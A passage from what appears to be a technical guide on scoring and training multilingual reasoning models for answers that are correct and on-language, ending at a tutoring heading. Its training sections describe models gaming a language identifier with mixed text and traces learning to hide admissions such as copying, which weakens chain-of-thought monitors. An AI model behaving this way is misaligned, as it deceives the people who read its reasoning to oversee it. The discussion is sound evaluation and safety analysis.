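The joint score can also include legibility and coverage. The evaluator sets a minimum grade for each, such as 3 out of 4, and counts the responses that meet every requirement. Reporting the count after adding each requirement shows how many responses are lost at each step. Here are invented results for 100 Greek questions.

| Responses that are | Model P | Model Q |
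|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84 | 78 |
| Correct and on-language | 76 | 70 |
| Correct, on-language and legible | 72 | 58 |
| Correct, on-language, legible and complete | 50 | 55 |

Model P leads until the last row, where it loses 22 responses because their traces skip steps. Model Q's main problem is unclear writing.

Every added requirement also adds measurement error. If the tests for language, legibility and coverage each wrongly fail 5% of good traces, and do so independently, about 14% of good traces will fail at least one test. In a weighted sum, the legibility grades should not include the zeros that Emmons and colleagues give to off-language traces, because those traces would then lose points for both language and legibility.

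Evaluators who prefer partial credit to a minimum grade have to decide whether to combine the parts for each response or after averaging, since the results can differ. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that need several facts, scores both the answer and the supporting facts a model cites. Precision is the share of what the model gave that belongs in the reference, recall is the share of the reference that the model gave, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The joint F1 multiplies the two precisions together and the two recalls together, then takes the harmonic mean of the products. Suppose the answer has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and the facts have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Each has an F1 of 0.67, and multiplying the two F1 scores gives 0.44, but the joint F1 is 0.5.

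#### Grading only correct answers

Emmons and colleagues grade only traces that led to correct answers, so their average grade doesn't reflect how often a model answers correctly. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, with legible traces for 80 of them, while another answers 40 correctly, with legible traces for 38. Among correct answers, the less accurate model has the higher share of legible traces, 95% against 89%. But across all 100 questions, a user gets both a correct answer and a legible trace 80 times from the first model and 38 times from the second. Multiplying accuracy by the share of legible traces among correct answers gives these combined rates, 80% and 38%.

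The traces behind wrong answers still need a separate figure, such as the share in which native readers can find the error.

#### Faithfulness

Faithfulness can't be another requirement in the count, because the tests don't establish whether an individual trace is faithful. Multiplying the joint score by a faithfulness rate would have the same problem as multiplying the other rates together, because it would combine them without accounting for how the cases overlap. If a planted error changes 60% of a model's answers, that figure doesn't show how many of those cases have legible traces in the user's language.

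The evaluator can instead use faithfulness as a minimum standard for each model and language if the faithfulness result meets the reliability conditions set out earlier. Otherwise, the result belongs beside the score, marked as inconclusive or untested where necessary.

### Averaging over languages

M-Thinker-1.5B, a smaller version of the model, averaged 40.65% on the joint score across MMATH's ten languages after its second round of training. It scored 2.80% in Arabic, where it answered 37.14% of the questions correctly but only 11.03% of its responses passed the language test. The other nine languages averaged 44.9%, so the near-total failure in Arabic lowered the overall average by only about four points.

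The average score can rise while the score for one language falls. Between the first and second rounds of training, M-Thinker-1.5B's average joint score rose from 36.88% to 40.65%, but its Arabic score fell from 6.39% to 2.80%. Arabic was not among the five languages Zhang and colleagues trained on. An evaluator should therefore report scores for trained and untrained languages separately.

Including English in the average can hide the same problem. Zhang and colleagues trained M-Thinker-7B from a model with an average joint score of 17.99%. The starting model scored 65.14% in English and 45.00% in Chinese, but averaged only 8.7% across the other eight languages.

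*XHotpotQA* recommends averaging within each question language first and then giving every language equal weight, so that languages with many questions don't dominate. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) reports both this kind of average and one that weights every question equally. For a particular service, the best weight for each language is the share of users who write in it. If half the users wrote in Arabic and half in English, M-Thinker-1.5B's score would be 29.6%.

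None of these averages helps an Arabic speaker decide whether to use the model, so the evaluator should publish every language's score and point out the lowest. Interpreting the lowest score requires care because it is partly the result of bad luck. If a model were equally good in ten languages and each score had an independent standard error of three points, the lowest score would average four to five points below the true value.

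### What to report beside the number

The joint score is the best single number for a user who needs both a correct answer and a readable trace, because it counts only responses that have both. The evaluator should publish the shares of the other three outcomes beside it, for each language and for both the free and forced runs, so that readers who would accept an English trace can calculate their own score. The evaluator should also report the language test and its threshold, the share of unfinished responses, and the results for legibility, coverage and faithfulness.

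Some researchers report several measures instead of a single score. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report six, including the share of responses that reach the token limit without an answer and the number of words the model writes per correct answer. Sun and colleagues use three measures of how traces differ between languages.

The language detection behind a joint score also needs a human check. Zhang and colleagues had people check the trained models' responses to 20 questions per language for language switching. They found it in 55% of M-Thinker-1.5B's Thai responses and 45% of its Korean ones, although langdetect had passed more than 98% of the responses in both languages. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the figures were 25% in Thai and zero in six of the ten languages, with an average of 7%. The check was strict and may have counted a single foreign word as switching, but a user who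 needs a trace entirely in Thai should treat M-Thinker-1.5B's 32.72% joint score in Thai as too high.

#### Intervals that resample whole questions

The score needs an interval, and the simplest way to get one for any of these formulas is the bootstrap, which estimates how much the score would vary with a different set of questions:

1. Draw questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set.
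2. For each question drawn, include all its translations, all the repeated runs and every model's responses, each with its answer and language verdicts.
3. Recalculate each model's score and the differences between models.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

The bootstrap should draw whole questions because translations of the same problem aren't independent. Suppose a test has 250 questions in ten languages and the joint score is 60%. Treating the 2,500 responses as independent gives a margin of error of about 1.9 points either way. If each question had the same outcome in every language, the margin would be 6.1 points. The actual margin is somewhere in between, and the bootstrap estimates it. Diskind and colleagues' test of factual recall has about 18,000 queries on only 2,000 subjects, so an evaluator should resample subjects rather than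 individual queries.

The evaluator should draw problems separately from each of MMATH's four source sets, because the sets have equal weight in the overall score. Changing the outcome of one AIME 2025 problem in every language moves that score by 1.7 points.

The bootstrap does not account for other sources of error. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of their models saved at 24 points late in training and kept the best one. If they chose it by its MMATH score, that score is probably somewhat too high, and resampling the questions would not correct it.

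It also leaves out variation between training runs, such as the 7.7-point spread between seeds in the Greek study, where the sampling error was about 3.4 points either way. The joint score can vary even more if a whole run changes language. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* reports three runs of a model trained on translated reasoning examples and tested on English arithmetic. Their consistency averaged 66.7%, with a standard error of 33.3 points, which is what two runs at 100% and one at zero would give. Their joint score averaged 56.5%, but probably no single run scored close to that.

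## Using the score to train models

Developers can use the joint score as a reward in training, but flaws in the scoring then become more serious. If a language identifier mislabels some traces from a finished model, the reported score is slightly wrong. In reinforcement learning, the same mistake changes the model, because training makes high-scoring responses more likely, even when the score is wrong. For example, if traces full of English words sometimes pass as Greek and also reach correct answers more often, the model will learn to write more of them.

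The weight on language also matters more in training, because the score's weights help determine which language the model ends up reasoning in. In an evaluation, readers who dislike the weights can recalculate the score.

### When a reward favours the user's language

A model's accuracy may differ depending on whether it reasons in Greek or English. Training makes the model more likely to reason in Greek if its Greek traces receive a higher average reward than its English ones.

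For the SLC-RL model in the previous section, Zhang and colleagues used a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for a response in the user's language. A Greek response earns 0.9p + 0.1 on average and an English one earns 0.9q, so Greek earns more if:

q − p < 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11

Progressive code-switching, the training method that Wang, Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, adds a language bonus only to correct answers. A correct response earns 1.1 if enough of its steps are in the target language and 1 if not. A wrong answer earns 0.1 in either language, and badly formatted or repetitive responses earn nothing. The average is 1.1p + 0.1(1 − p) = p + 0.1 for Greek and q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.9q + 0.1 for English. Greek earns more if:

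p > 0.9q

M-Thinker gives a reward of −1 to any response that fails the language or format check, 0 to a wrong answer that passes both, and 1 + c to a correct answer that passes both. DeepSeek-V3 assigns c, a grade from 0 to 1, based on how well the trace's intermediate results match those of the model's own English trace. For a question in Greek, a correctly formatted Greek trace therefore earns at least 0, while an English trace earns −1 even if its answer is correct.

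*LANG*, a method from May 2026, scores a response 1 if its answer, language and format are all correct, and 0 otherwise. This is the joint score for a single response plus a format check. This score favours Greek whenever p is above zero.

| Reward | Average for Greek | Average for English | Greek accuracy needed if English is 80% | If English is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for correctness + 0.1 for language | 0.9p + 0.1 | 0.9q | Over 69% | Over 9% |
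| Progressive code-switching | p + 0.1 | 0.9q + 0.1 | Over 72% | Over 18% |
| M-Thinker | p(1 + c) | −1 | Any | Any |
| LANG | p | 0 | Over 0% | Over 0% |

On very hard questions, where accuracy with English reasoning is below 11%, the 0.9 + 0.1 reward gives a higher average score to Greek traces than to English ones, even if the Greek traces never lead to a correct answer. Progressive code-switching avoids this problem because it gives no language bonus for a wrong answer.

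The effect of a language reward also depends on which part of the response is checked. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes CURE-Med, a method for medical questions whose reward gives 0.65 to correctness, 0.30 to language and 0.05 to format. If the language check covered the trace, a weight of 0.30 would make up for an accuracy gap of up to 46 points. But CURE-Med checks only the language of the final answer, so a response with an English trace and a Swahili answer can earn the full 0.30. The reward therefore favours whichever trace language leads to more correct answers.

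*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect the average reward to decide the outcome of training. It treats a model as a mixture of fixed ways of responding and proves that training moves all the weight to those with the highest average reward. In one of the paper's experiments, a model reasoned in either English or Chinese. Reasoning in English gave correct answers on only one set of questions, and reasoning in Chinese only on another. Training on either set made the model worse on the other, as expected if training had selected a language.

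With two languages, their equations reduce to a short formula. Let s be the share of traces in Greek, and R₁ and R₂ the average rewards for Greek and English:

rate of change of log(s / (1 − s)) = 2s(1 − s)(R₁ − R₂)

The difference in rewards determines the direction of the change, but the speed also depends on s. When 1% of traces are in Greek, the change is about 25 times slower than when half are. The formula assumes that accuracy in each language stays fixed, but real training can improve both.

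### When no sampled trace is in the target language

All these methods use the group scoring described earlier. In the Ukrainian example, where two of eight Ukrainian traces and six of eight English ones were correct, a reward for correctness alone gave the Ukrainian traces a total of −4. Their total is still −3.3 with the 0.9 + 0.1 reward and −3.7 with progressive code-switching's reward, so English still gains. The total rises to +3.0 with LANG's reward and to +7.2 with M-Thinker's, leaving out M-Thinker's grade for matching the English trace. With M-Thinker's reward, a wrong answer with a Ukrainian trace scores +0.5, while a correct answer with an English trace scores −0.9.

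If all 16 traces are in English, the model learns nothing about language from any of these rewards. M-Thinker gives every response −1, so each reward equals the average and the update is zero. The update is also zero with LANG, which gives every response 0. With the other two, no response earns the language bonus, so the model learns only from which answers were correct. If 1% of a model's traces are in Ukrainian, about 15% of groups of 16 will contain at least one, but if 0.1% are, fewer than 2% of groups will.

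Teams use different methods to ensure that some sampled responses earn the language reward. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on about 20,000 correct responses in five languages. They then kept only questions for which some, but not all, of eight sampled responses were both correct and on-language. When they skipped either step, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was still more than 99% on-language in the five training languages, but its joint score in those languages fell by about two points.

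Wang, Liu and colleagues start with an easier language requirement. They translate 30% of the lines in English traces into the target language and fine-tune the model on the mixed-language traces. During the reinforcement learning that follows, they initially give the bonus to any correct response with at least 10% of its steps in the target language. Every 40 updates, the threshold rises by ten percentage points if at least 90% of the correct, well-formatted responses meet it, up to a maximum of 95%.

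*LANG* instead puts part of a worked solution in the prompt, in the language of the question. The share of the solution shown falls during training:

share shown = ½(1 + cos(πt / T))

Here t is the current training step and T is the step at which the hints end. The model sees the whole solution at the start, half of it midway and none at the end. Hints end sooner for a group of languages if the model is already producing successful responses in them. Gradually withdrawing the hints is important because, in a pilot experiment that kept them throughout training, the model earned higher training rewards than one without hints but did worse on the test, where it had none. Its responses also became longer, mostly through repetition.

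### Results from different starting models

All three studies tested on MMATH and compared their method with simpler rewards. The table shows joint scores. M-Thinker's scores are from its first round of training, because the simpler rewards used the same data as that round.

| Study | Starting model | Reward for correct answers only | With a simple language reward | M-Thinker | The study's own new method |
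|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 8.1% | 9.7% | 36.9% | M-Thinker |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 12.3% | 45.0% | 57.7% | M-Thinker |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.0% | 20.2% | 23.4% | 32.3% |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.1% | 30.2% | 34.0% | 37.1% |
| *LANG* | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.3% | 16.8% | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.3% | 26.3% | 24.4% | 28.6% |

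The rows aren't comparable. Before further training, Zhang and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model, which had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, solved 58.6% of the problems, while the Qwen2.5 model of about the same size solved 23.8%. Wang, Liu and colleagues average over five languages, none of them English, and require 90% of the steps to be in the user's language. The other two studies average over ten languages and check the language of the whole response.

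In each study, the team's own method scores highest. M-Thinker beats a simple language reward by 27 points on Zhang and colleagues' smaller model, but falls slightly behind such a reward in *LANG*. Teams may tune rival methods less carefully than their own, and M-Thinker may also suit models that already reason well in English. LANG leads the simple reward by 2.3 points on the larger model and 0.9 on the smaller one, far less than the spread between random seeds in the Greek study.

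The break-even rule explains some of the results for the 0.9 + 0.1 reward. After the initial fine-tuning, about half of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to French questions were in French, so training had many French responses to reward. But the model's accuracy was 24% on French questions and 46% on English ones, a 22-point gap that was twice the 11-point limit, and training reduced its French responses to zero. The seven-billion-parameter model had a gap of only 3 points, and after training nearly all its responses to French questions were in French. These accuracies are only rough estimates of p and q, because not all responses to French questions were in French.

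Japanese and Thai fit less well. The larger model's accuracy on questions in those languages was about 15 points below its English accuracy, yet by the end of training it answered more than 90% of them in the language of the question. The accuracy gap may have been smaller on the training questions than on MMATH. The same model stayed at 0% in Korean. Before training, it had answered fewer than 1% of Korean questions in Korean, so it may have had almost nothing to learn from.

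A strong language reward can lower accuracy. After one round of training, the smaller M-Thinker model was 14 points less accurate in the five training languages than a model of the same size rewarded only for correct answers, and the larger one was 9 points less accurate. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) also found that enforcing the question's language significantly reduced performance.

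With progressive code-switching, the same comparison shows no loss for the four-billion-parameter model (33.0% against 32.9%) and a loss of 1.8 points for the eight-billion-parameter one. However, the two versions also had different fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning. Training responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, and Wang, Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the method works with much longer traces.

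They also tried replacing the rising threshold with a bonus for each correct answer, equal to 0.1 times the share of on-language steps. Fully Greek and fully English traces get the same rewards as before, so the break-even point is still p = 0.9q. But the model switched language sooner and was less accurate at every stage of training. The break-even rule can show which language a reward favours, but not how much accuracy the model loses during training.

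### Mixed text that passes as Thai

Wang, Liu and colleagues' version of M-Thinker produced the Thai response that langdetect passed despite its English and Chinese words. The question was how likely a random odd number below 2010 is to have a reciprocal with a finite decimal expansion. One line of the trace combines the Thai word for "condition", the Chinese for "must" and the English "factors into". The answer, 202, was correct, so the response earned the full reward for correctness. It received no language penalty because langdetect had passed it.

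Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that M-Thinker's two rewards together produced this, because the grade for matching the English trace favours English and Chinese habits of reasoning, while the language check requires only enough Thai to pass the identifier. Zhang and colleagues' own human check partly supports this explanation, since it found language switching in many Thai responses that langdetect had passed.

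Mixed-language traces can earn more reward than Thai ones if the identifier passes enough of them as Thai. Let p be the accuracy of Thai traces, m the accuracy of mixed traces, and e the share of mixed traces that pass as Thai. With LANG's reward, mixed traces earn more if em > p. With M-Thinker's, leaving out the grade for matching, they earn more if em − (1 − e) > p. If Thai traces are right 30% of the time and mixed ones 60%, e must be above 50% with LANG's reward, or above 81% with M-Thinker's. Those are high rates, but if the identifier nearly always passes one particular kind of mixture, training can make that kind common.

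Scoring each step exposed the problem. The table shows results for the four-billion-parameter models on MMATH. The stricter columns count a correct answer only if at least 90% of its reasoning steps are in the user's language.

| Training | French, correct | French, correct and on-language | Thai, correct | Thai, correct and on-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reward for the whole response's language | 29.3% | 14.6% | 27.8% | 26.6% |
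| M-Thinker | 36.5% | 10.1% | 35.1% | 26.1% |
| Progressive code-switching | 36.0% | 35.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% |

Wang, Liu and colleagues consider the simple reward largely effective and blame the combination of rewards in M-Thinker. The Thai results fit that view, since few of the correct answers produced with the simple reward fail the stricter test. In French, however, half of them fail, so a whole-response check can pass many responses that the stricter test rejects, even without a grade for matching English.

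Progressive code-switching does best partly because its training used almost the same measure as the test. Its outputs could still have contained undetected English inside long lines, but the team checked the longest lines and found little sign of this.

### Whether rewarding traces makes them less informative

Many safety researchers object to any reward that depends on what a trace contains. Suppose a model copies the answer to the syrup question from a solution left in the prompt, and its trace mentions the copying. If a grader lowers the reward because of that mention, the model can stop copying or stop mentioning it. Training may favour the second because it keeps the correct answer, and a monitor reading the trace would then have less evidence of the copying. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere worry that changes in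 training may easily weaken monitors' ability to detect misbehaviour in traces.

Developers can also expose traces to graders by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the outside group Redwood Research, reports that during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, language models that helped set the reward could read the traces. OpenAI presented evidence that the accident hadn't damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis. That is some reassurance about accidental exposure, but it doesn't show that developers can safely grade traces on purpose.

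OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, calls preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program". It also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its trace and better at controlling what it writes there. The overview does not explain these changes, so it is not evidence that grading caused them.

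Developers who reward language consistency can reply that a language check doesn't judge content. A Greek trace passes whether it admits to copying the answer or invents a calculation. An evaluator can test this by adding a Greek sentence such as «Αντέγραψα την απάντηση» ("I copied the answer") to a sample of Greek traces and recalculating their rewards. If the rewards don't change, the check doesn't directly penalize the admission.

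M-Thinker's full reward might well fail this test. Its judge compares a trace's intermediate results with those in the English trace, so a correct answer earns a higher reward if its trace shows the expected calculation. A trace that accurately shows a guess or an unusual route could earn less than one with an invented derivation. The defence therefore applies to M-Thinker's language penalty, but not to its grade for matching the English trace.

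Even a check that only tests language can affect what a model discloses. If the copied solution was in English, a model reasoning honestly in Greek might quote it, and a strict language identifier could fail the response for the quotation. Penalizing language switches also removes a warning sign that monitors could use.

A larger risk, which forced traces share, is that the Greek text accompanies the computation without contributing to it. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared their models' internal states for English and for the target languages. After progressive code-switching, the two were about as similar in the middle layers as in a model that reasoned in English. In the last layers, which are closer to the choice of words, they were less similar than in the other models. The researchers see this as a sign that the method carries English reasoning ability over into other languages. But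 the same pattern could appear if the target-language trace had little effect on the answer.

### Safeguards

The developer needs a held-out language identifier, one that plays no part in training, to test the trained model. All three studies used langdetect both to calculate the reward and to score the trained models, so a model that learned to exploit langdetect's mistakes would also score well on the test. The held-out identifier should work differently, for example by counting letters in each script if the reward uses langdetect. The developer shouldn't use it to choose between saved versions of the model, because repeated selection would gradually favour versions that exploit its mistakes. If scores rise on the training identifier but stay flat on the held-out one, the model is probably learning to pass the check without using more of the target language.

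Native readers should examine traces from several points in training, especially traces on which the language identifiers disagree. They should also grade legibility. The sample has to be large enough to reveal a moderate problem. With 20 responses per language, as in Zhang and colleagues' human check, a problem that affects up to about 14% of responses could still go unseen. With 100, the limit is about 3%.

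The developer should run the faithfulness tests on the same questions before and after training. The developer also needs a control model trained only for correct answers, because comparing just the starting and final models would mix the effect of the language reward with that of the other reinforcement learning. Suppose each model gives 200 answers that follow a planted hint, and the traces mention the hint in 40% of cases before training, 30% after training for correctness alone and 20% after training with both rewards. The language reward would then account for a fall of 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. With 100 answers per model, the margin would be about 12 points, so the fall could be due to chance.

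OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment. OpenAI has also released test sets and code for measuring it, which other developers could run before and after adding a language reward. To learn whether Greek traces have become less informative, they would need to run the tests in Greek and have Greek readers confirm that the monitor detects admissions in the traces.

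## Deciding between readable traces and higher accuracy

Suppose a model answers 90% of Greek questions correctly when it reasons in English and 85% when it reasons in Greek. The joint score favours reasoning in Greek, because it counts a correct answer only if the trace is also in Greek. But Greek traces are the better choice for a user only if they help her enough to make up for the extra wrong answers. The benefit is usually that she can catch mistakes, so the decision depends on how people use the traces.

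### Five questions

The evaluator can take these questions in order and stop as soon as one settles the choice.

1. Does anyone read the trace? If no user, teacher, auditor or safety monitor does, choose the more accurate version.
2. Can the reader act on it? The reader needs enough knowledge to recognise a mistake and a way to reject the answer. If a system carries out the answer before anyone can object, a readable trace only helps to explain the damage afterwards.
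3. Is there another way to check the answer? If a cheap and reliable check exists, accuracy comes first.
4. What does an undetected error cost? If the answer is "very little", reading traces isn't worth anyone's time.
5. How much accuracy does on-language reasoning cost for this model, this language and this type of question? If the cost is close to zero, choose on-language traces. Otherwise, the evaluator has to weigh the lost accuracy against the errors that readers catch.

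There is little evidence on the first question. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and eight said they reviewed traces sometimes or often. But the researchers picked them for their familiarity with such models, so their habits are weak evidence of a parent's. A service can count how many of its users open the trace, which gives an upper limit on how many read it.

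### Counting undetected errors

Let A be the model's accuracy and d the share of wrong answers that the reader catches. Then:

undetected errors = (1 − A) × (1 − d)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the parent catches 10% of wrong answers when the trace is in English, because a few are obviously absurd, and 50% when it is in Greek. With English traces, 10% of answers are wrong and she misses 90% of those, so undetected errors make up 9% of all answers. With Greek traces, 15% are wrong and she misses half, so undetected errors make up 7.5%. She therefore believes fewer wrong answers with Greek traces, even though the model gives more of them.

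Both versions leave 9% of answers wrong and uncaught when she catches 40% of the errors with Greek traces (0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09). This break-even rate depends heavily on the model's starting accuracy. The table holds the accuracy loss at five points and the catch rate for English traces at 10%.

| Accuracy, English traces | Accuracy, Greek traces | Undetected errors, English traces | Catch rate needed with Greek traces |
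|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 36% | 20% |
| 90% | 85% | 9% | 40% |
| 99% | 94% | 0.9% | 85% |

In the last row, reasoning in Greek makes wrong answers six times as common, and few readers could catch enough of the errors to make up for that. A five-point loss in accuracy is therefore harder to justify in an excellent model than in a mediocre one.

The formula treats a caught error as harmless, although the parent still has no answer. It also leaves open whether the extra errors are as easy to catch as the others. Mistakes may be obvious if requiring Greek makes the model's reasoning muddled, but a single wrong step in fluent Greek may be harder to spot than before.

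### False alarms and reading time

Readers also reject correct answers. Let f be the share of correct answers they reject, h the cost of an undetected error, k the cost of dealing with a rejected answer and r the cost of reading one trace. The cost per question is then:

h × (1 − A)(1 − d) + k × [A × f + (1 − A) × d] + r

Suppose the parent rejects 5% of correct answers when she can't read the trace and 20% when she can. For 1,000 questions, the earlier example becomes:

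| | English traces | Greek traces |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 150 |
| Undetected errors | 90 | 75 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 75 |
| Correct answers rejected | 45 | 170 |

The Greek traces prevent 15 undetected errors but lead to 190 more rejected answers. If reading a trace takes one minute and following up a rejected answer takes five, the Greek traces add 1,950 minutes of work, or 130 minutes for each error prevented. That much extra work is worthwhile for a question about a child's medicine but far too much for a crossword clue.

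A minute is a reasonable guess for the time spent reading each trace. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people solved ten logic problems with an AI assistant. Sessions averaged 43 minutes when the assistant gave only answers, 51 when it showed full traces and 59 when it showed summaries. Some of the extra time went on survey questions that only the groups with traces or summaries answered.

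### How well people catch errors

The catch rate matters most in these calculations, and experiments suggest that a readable trace doesn't always raise it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems used concepts the participants had studied but were too hard for most of them to solve. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each group of about 25 saw different material with the answers. The shares below are not in the paper but follow from its accuracy and recall figures.

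| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 39% |
| The full trace | 45% | 24% |
| A summary of the trace | 48% | 35% |
| An explanation of why the answer is right | 42% | 25% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 53% | 32% |

The trace did not help people catch wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade without informing, and that only the arguments for and against improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their data, readers with a full trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as readers with both arguments, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer. The trace helped by making people less likely to reject correct answers, the reverse of the assumption in the syrup example. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, though, so a gap of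 less than about 14 points in the middle column could be chance.

Fernandes and colleagues also found that showing people the assistant's reasoning didn't help them solve more problems. The assistant was right on five of the ten problems. People who saw only its answers solved 6.18 on average, those who also saw summaries solved 6.11, and those who saw full traces solved 5.46. The full traces came from a different, smaller model and hid the final answer behind a button, so the trace itself may not have caused the drop. Comparing summaries with answers alone is cleaner because both used GPT-5. Summaries raised average trust from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale without raising scores.

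People do better when an experimenter asks them to look for an error in the reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 participants one moral judgment by a model, with its reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants reported an error in 69% of traces with a planted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of sound traces. Confident wording made them less likely to notice an error, and those who agreed with the model's judgment reported fewer errors.

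The layout of a trace also matters, and readers may not know which layout helps them. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants found the planted error in 95.5% of flawed traces and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of sound ones. When the trace split the problem into subproblems, the figures were 90.5% and 20.8%. Yet participants most often named the subproblem format as the best for locating errors. The samples were tiny, since 2 false alarms in 26 sound traces and 5 in 24 would give the two false-alarm rates. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could find mistakes by comparing versions, which a parent with a single trace can't do.

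### Whether the reader's own language helps

All these experiments tested readers in one language. No published experiment seems to have compared how many errors people catch when the same answers come with traces in their own language and in another. Qi and colleagues suggest that traces in the user's language could increase trust, but more trust would be a drawback if people caught no more errors. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, found a high risk that people would rely too much on confidently worded answers in all five languages they studied, so reading in one's own language evidently doesn't remove that risk.

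Someone who reads no English can check more of a Greek trace than an English one. It is less clear which language is better for bilingual readers such as the pharmacist, and research on reading and decision-making is mixed. *Information literacy of U.S. and Indian engineering undergraduates* cites a study in which Indonesian students reported using more analytic reading strategies in their own language than in English, which suggests they would check a trace more carefully in their own language. But *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect*, a review, argues that proficient bilinguals often make better decisions in a foreign language, for reasons that researchers haven't settled. *False Memories in Native and Foreign Languages* sets out similar rival predictions for misleading details. A second language might make readers more cautious, or it might use up the attention they need for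 checking. None of this research concerned reasoning traces.

The 50% catch rate in the syrup example is therefore a guess, and an evaluator facing an important decision should measure it. Greek readers would judge a mixture of correct and wrong answers, each with the trace that one version of the model wrote. The errors should be the model's own, since planted ones may be easier to find. The evaluator would record how many wrong answers the readers reject, how many correct ones they reject and how long they take. If the true catch rate is 50%, the readers need to judge about 190 wrong answers for an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds the break-even rate of 40%. They need more if each reader judges several, because one person's judgments are not independent.

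To learn whether language alone makes a difference, the evaluator would instead have some bilingual readers read a trace in English and others read a professional Greek translation of it.

### Translating or summarising the trace

A service can also let the model reason in English and then translate the trace for the reader, which keeps accuracy at 90%. Suppose the translation hides one in ten of the errors the parent would have caught, so she catches 45% instead of 50%. Undetected errors are then 0.10 × 0.55, or 5.5% of answers, compared with 7.5% for Greek reasoning. If the translation hid half of the errors she would have caught, the undetected error rate would be 7.5%, the same as for Greek reasoning.

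Translation also shows the user, in Greek, what the model wrote in English while working on the problem, whereas a trace the model was forced to write in Greek may play no part in reaching the answer. But if the English trace misrepresents how the model reached its answer, the translation will too.

Translating English traces on request can take fewer tokens than reasoning in Greek, depending on how many users ask. Greek takes about 2.4 times as many tokens per word as English, so if an English trace has 1,000 tokens, a Greek trace with the same number of words has about 2,400. Reasoning in English and translating every trace takes about 3,400 tokens per question, but if only 5% of users ask for the translation, the average is about 1,120. On these figures, translating on request takes fewer tokens than reasoning in Greek unless more than about 58% of users ask. This doesn't count the tokens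 the translator reads in the original trace. Users who ask also have to wait for the translation.

Readers can't be expected to notice what a translation leaves out. In Park and colleagues' experiment, missing steps were the flaw that people caught least often, and a parent has no English original to compare. The evaluator has to test the translator before anyone relies on it:

- Match each sentence of the original with the most similar sentence in the translation, using the kind of sentence encoder that Sun and colleagues use to compare traces. A sentence without a close match may be missing. To find out how well this check works, delete known sentences from good translations and count how many deletions it detects.
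- Plant an error in the original, such as "30 ml a day" in the syrup calculation, and see whether it survives. A translator that quietly corrects the figure produces better Greek arithmetic and hides exactly what the parent needs to see.
- Check expressions of doubt. If the model writes "I'm guessing here", the Greek has to sound equally unsure. Rathi and colleagues note that people use and interpret such phrases very differently in different languages, so Greek readers have to judge this.
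- Repeat the coverage test, in which readers work out the missing answer from the steps. If they can do it with the original but not with the translation, the translation has lost something they needed.

Users may also want help judging a particular translation. *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) tested four aids with English speakers deciding whether a Spanish machine translation was safe to send: highlighted errors, an explanation by a language model, a translation back into English, and a table of questions and answers for comparing the two texts. The paper notes that earlier studies of aids such as back-translation found mixed effects on people's confidence and decisions, so a service shouldn't assume that adding a back-translation is enough.

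Summaries are quicker to read than full translations, but they leave things out. The service must decide what to keep, such as every figure used in the answer, every assumption and any result that the model found and then rejected. The evaluator can plant each of these in traces and count how often it appears in the summary. Even a summary that passes this test may do little to help the parent judge the answer, since summaries in Fernandes and colleagues' study raised trust without raising scores. A list of reasons for and against the answer, which had the highest catch rate in Palod and colleagues' experiment, would be worth testing alongside the summary. However, such a list is a new argument about the answer, not evidence of how the model reached it.

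### Four uses

#### Tutoring

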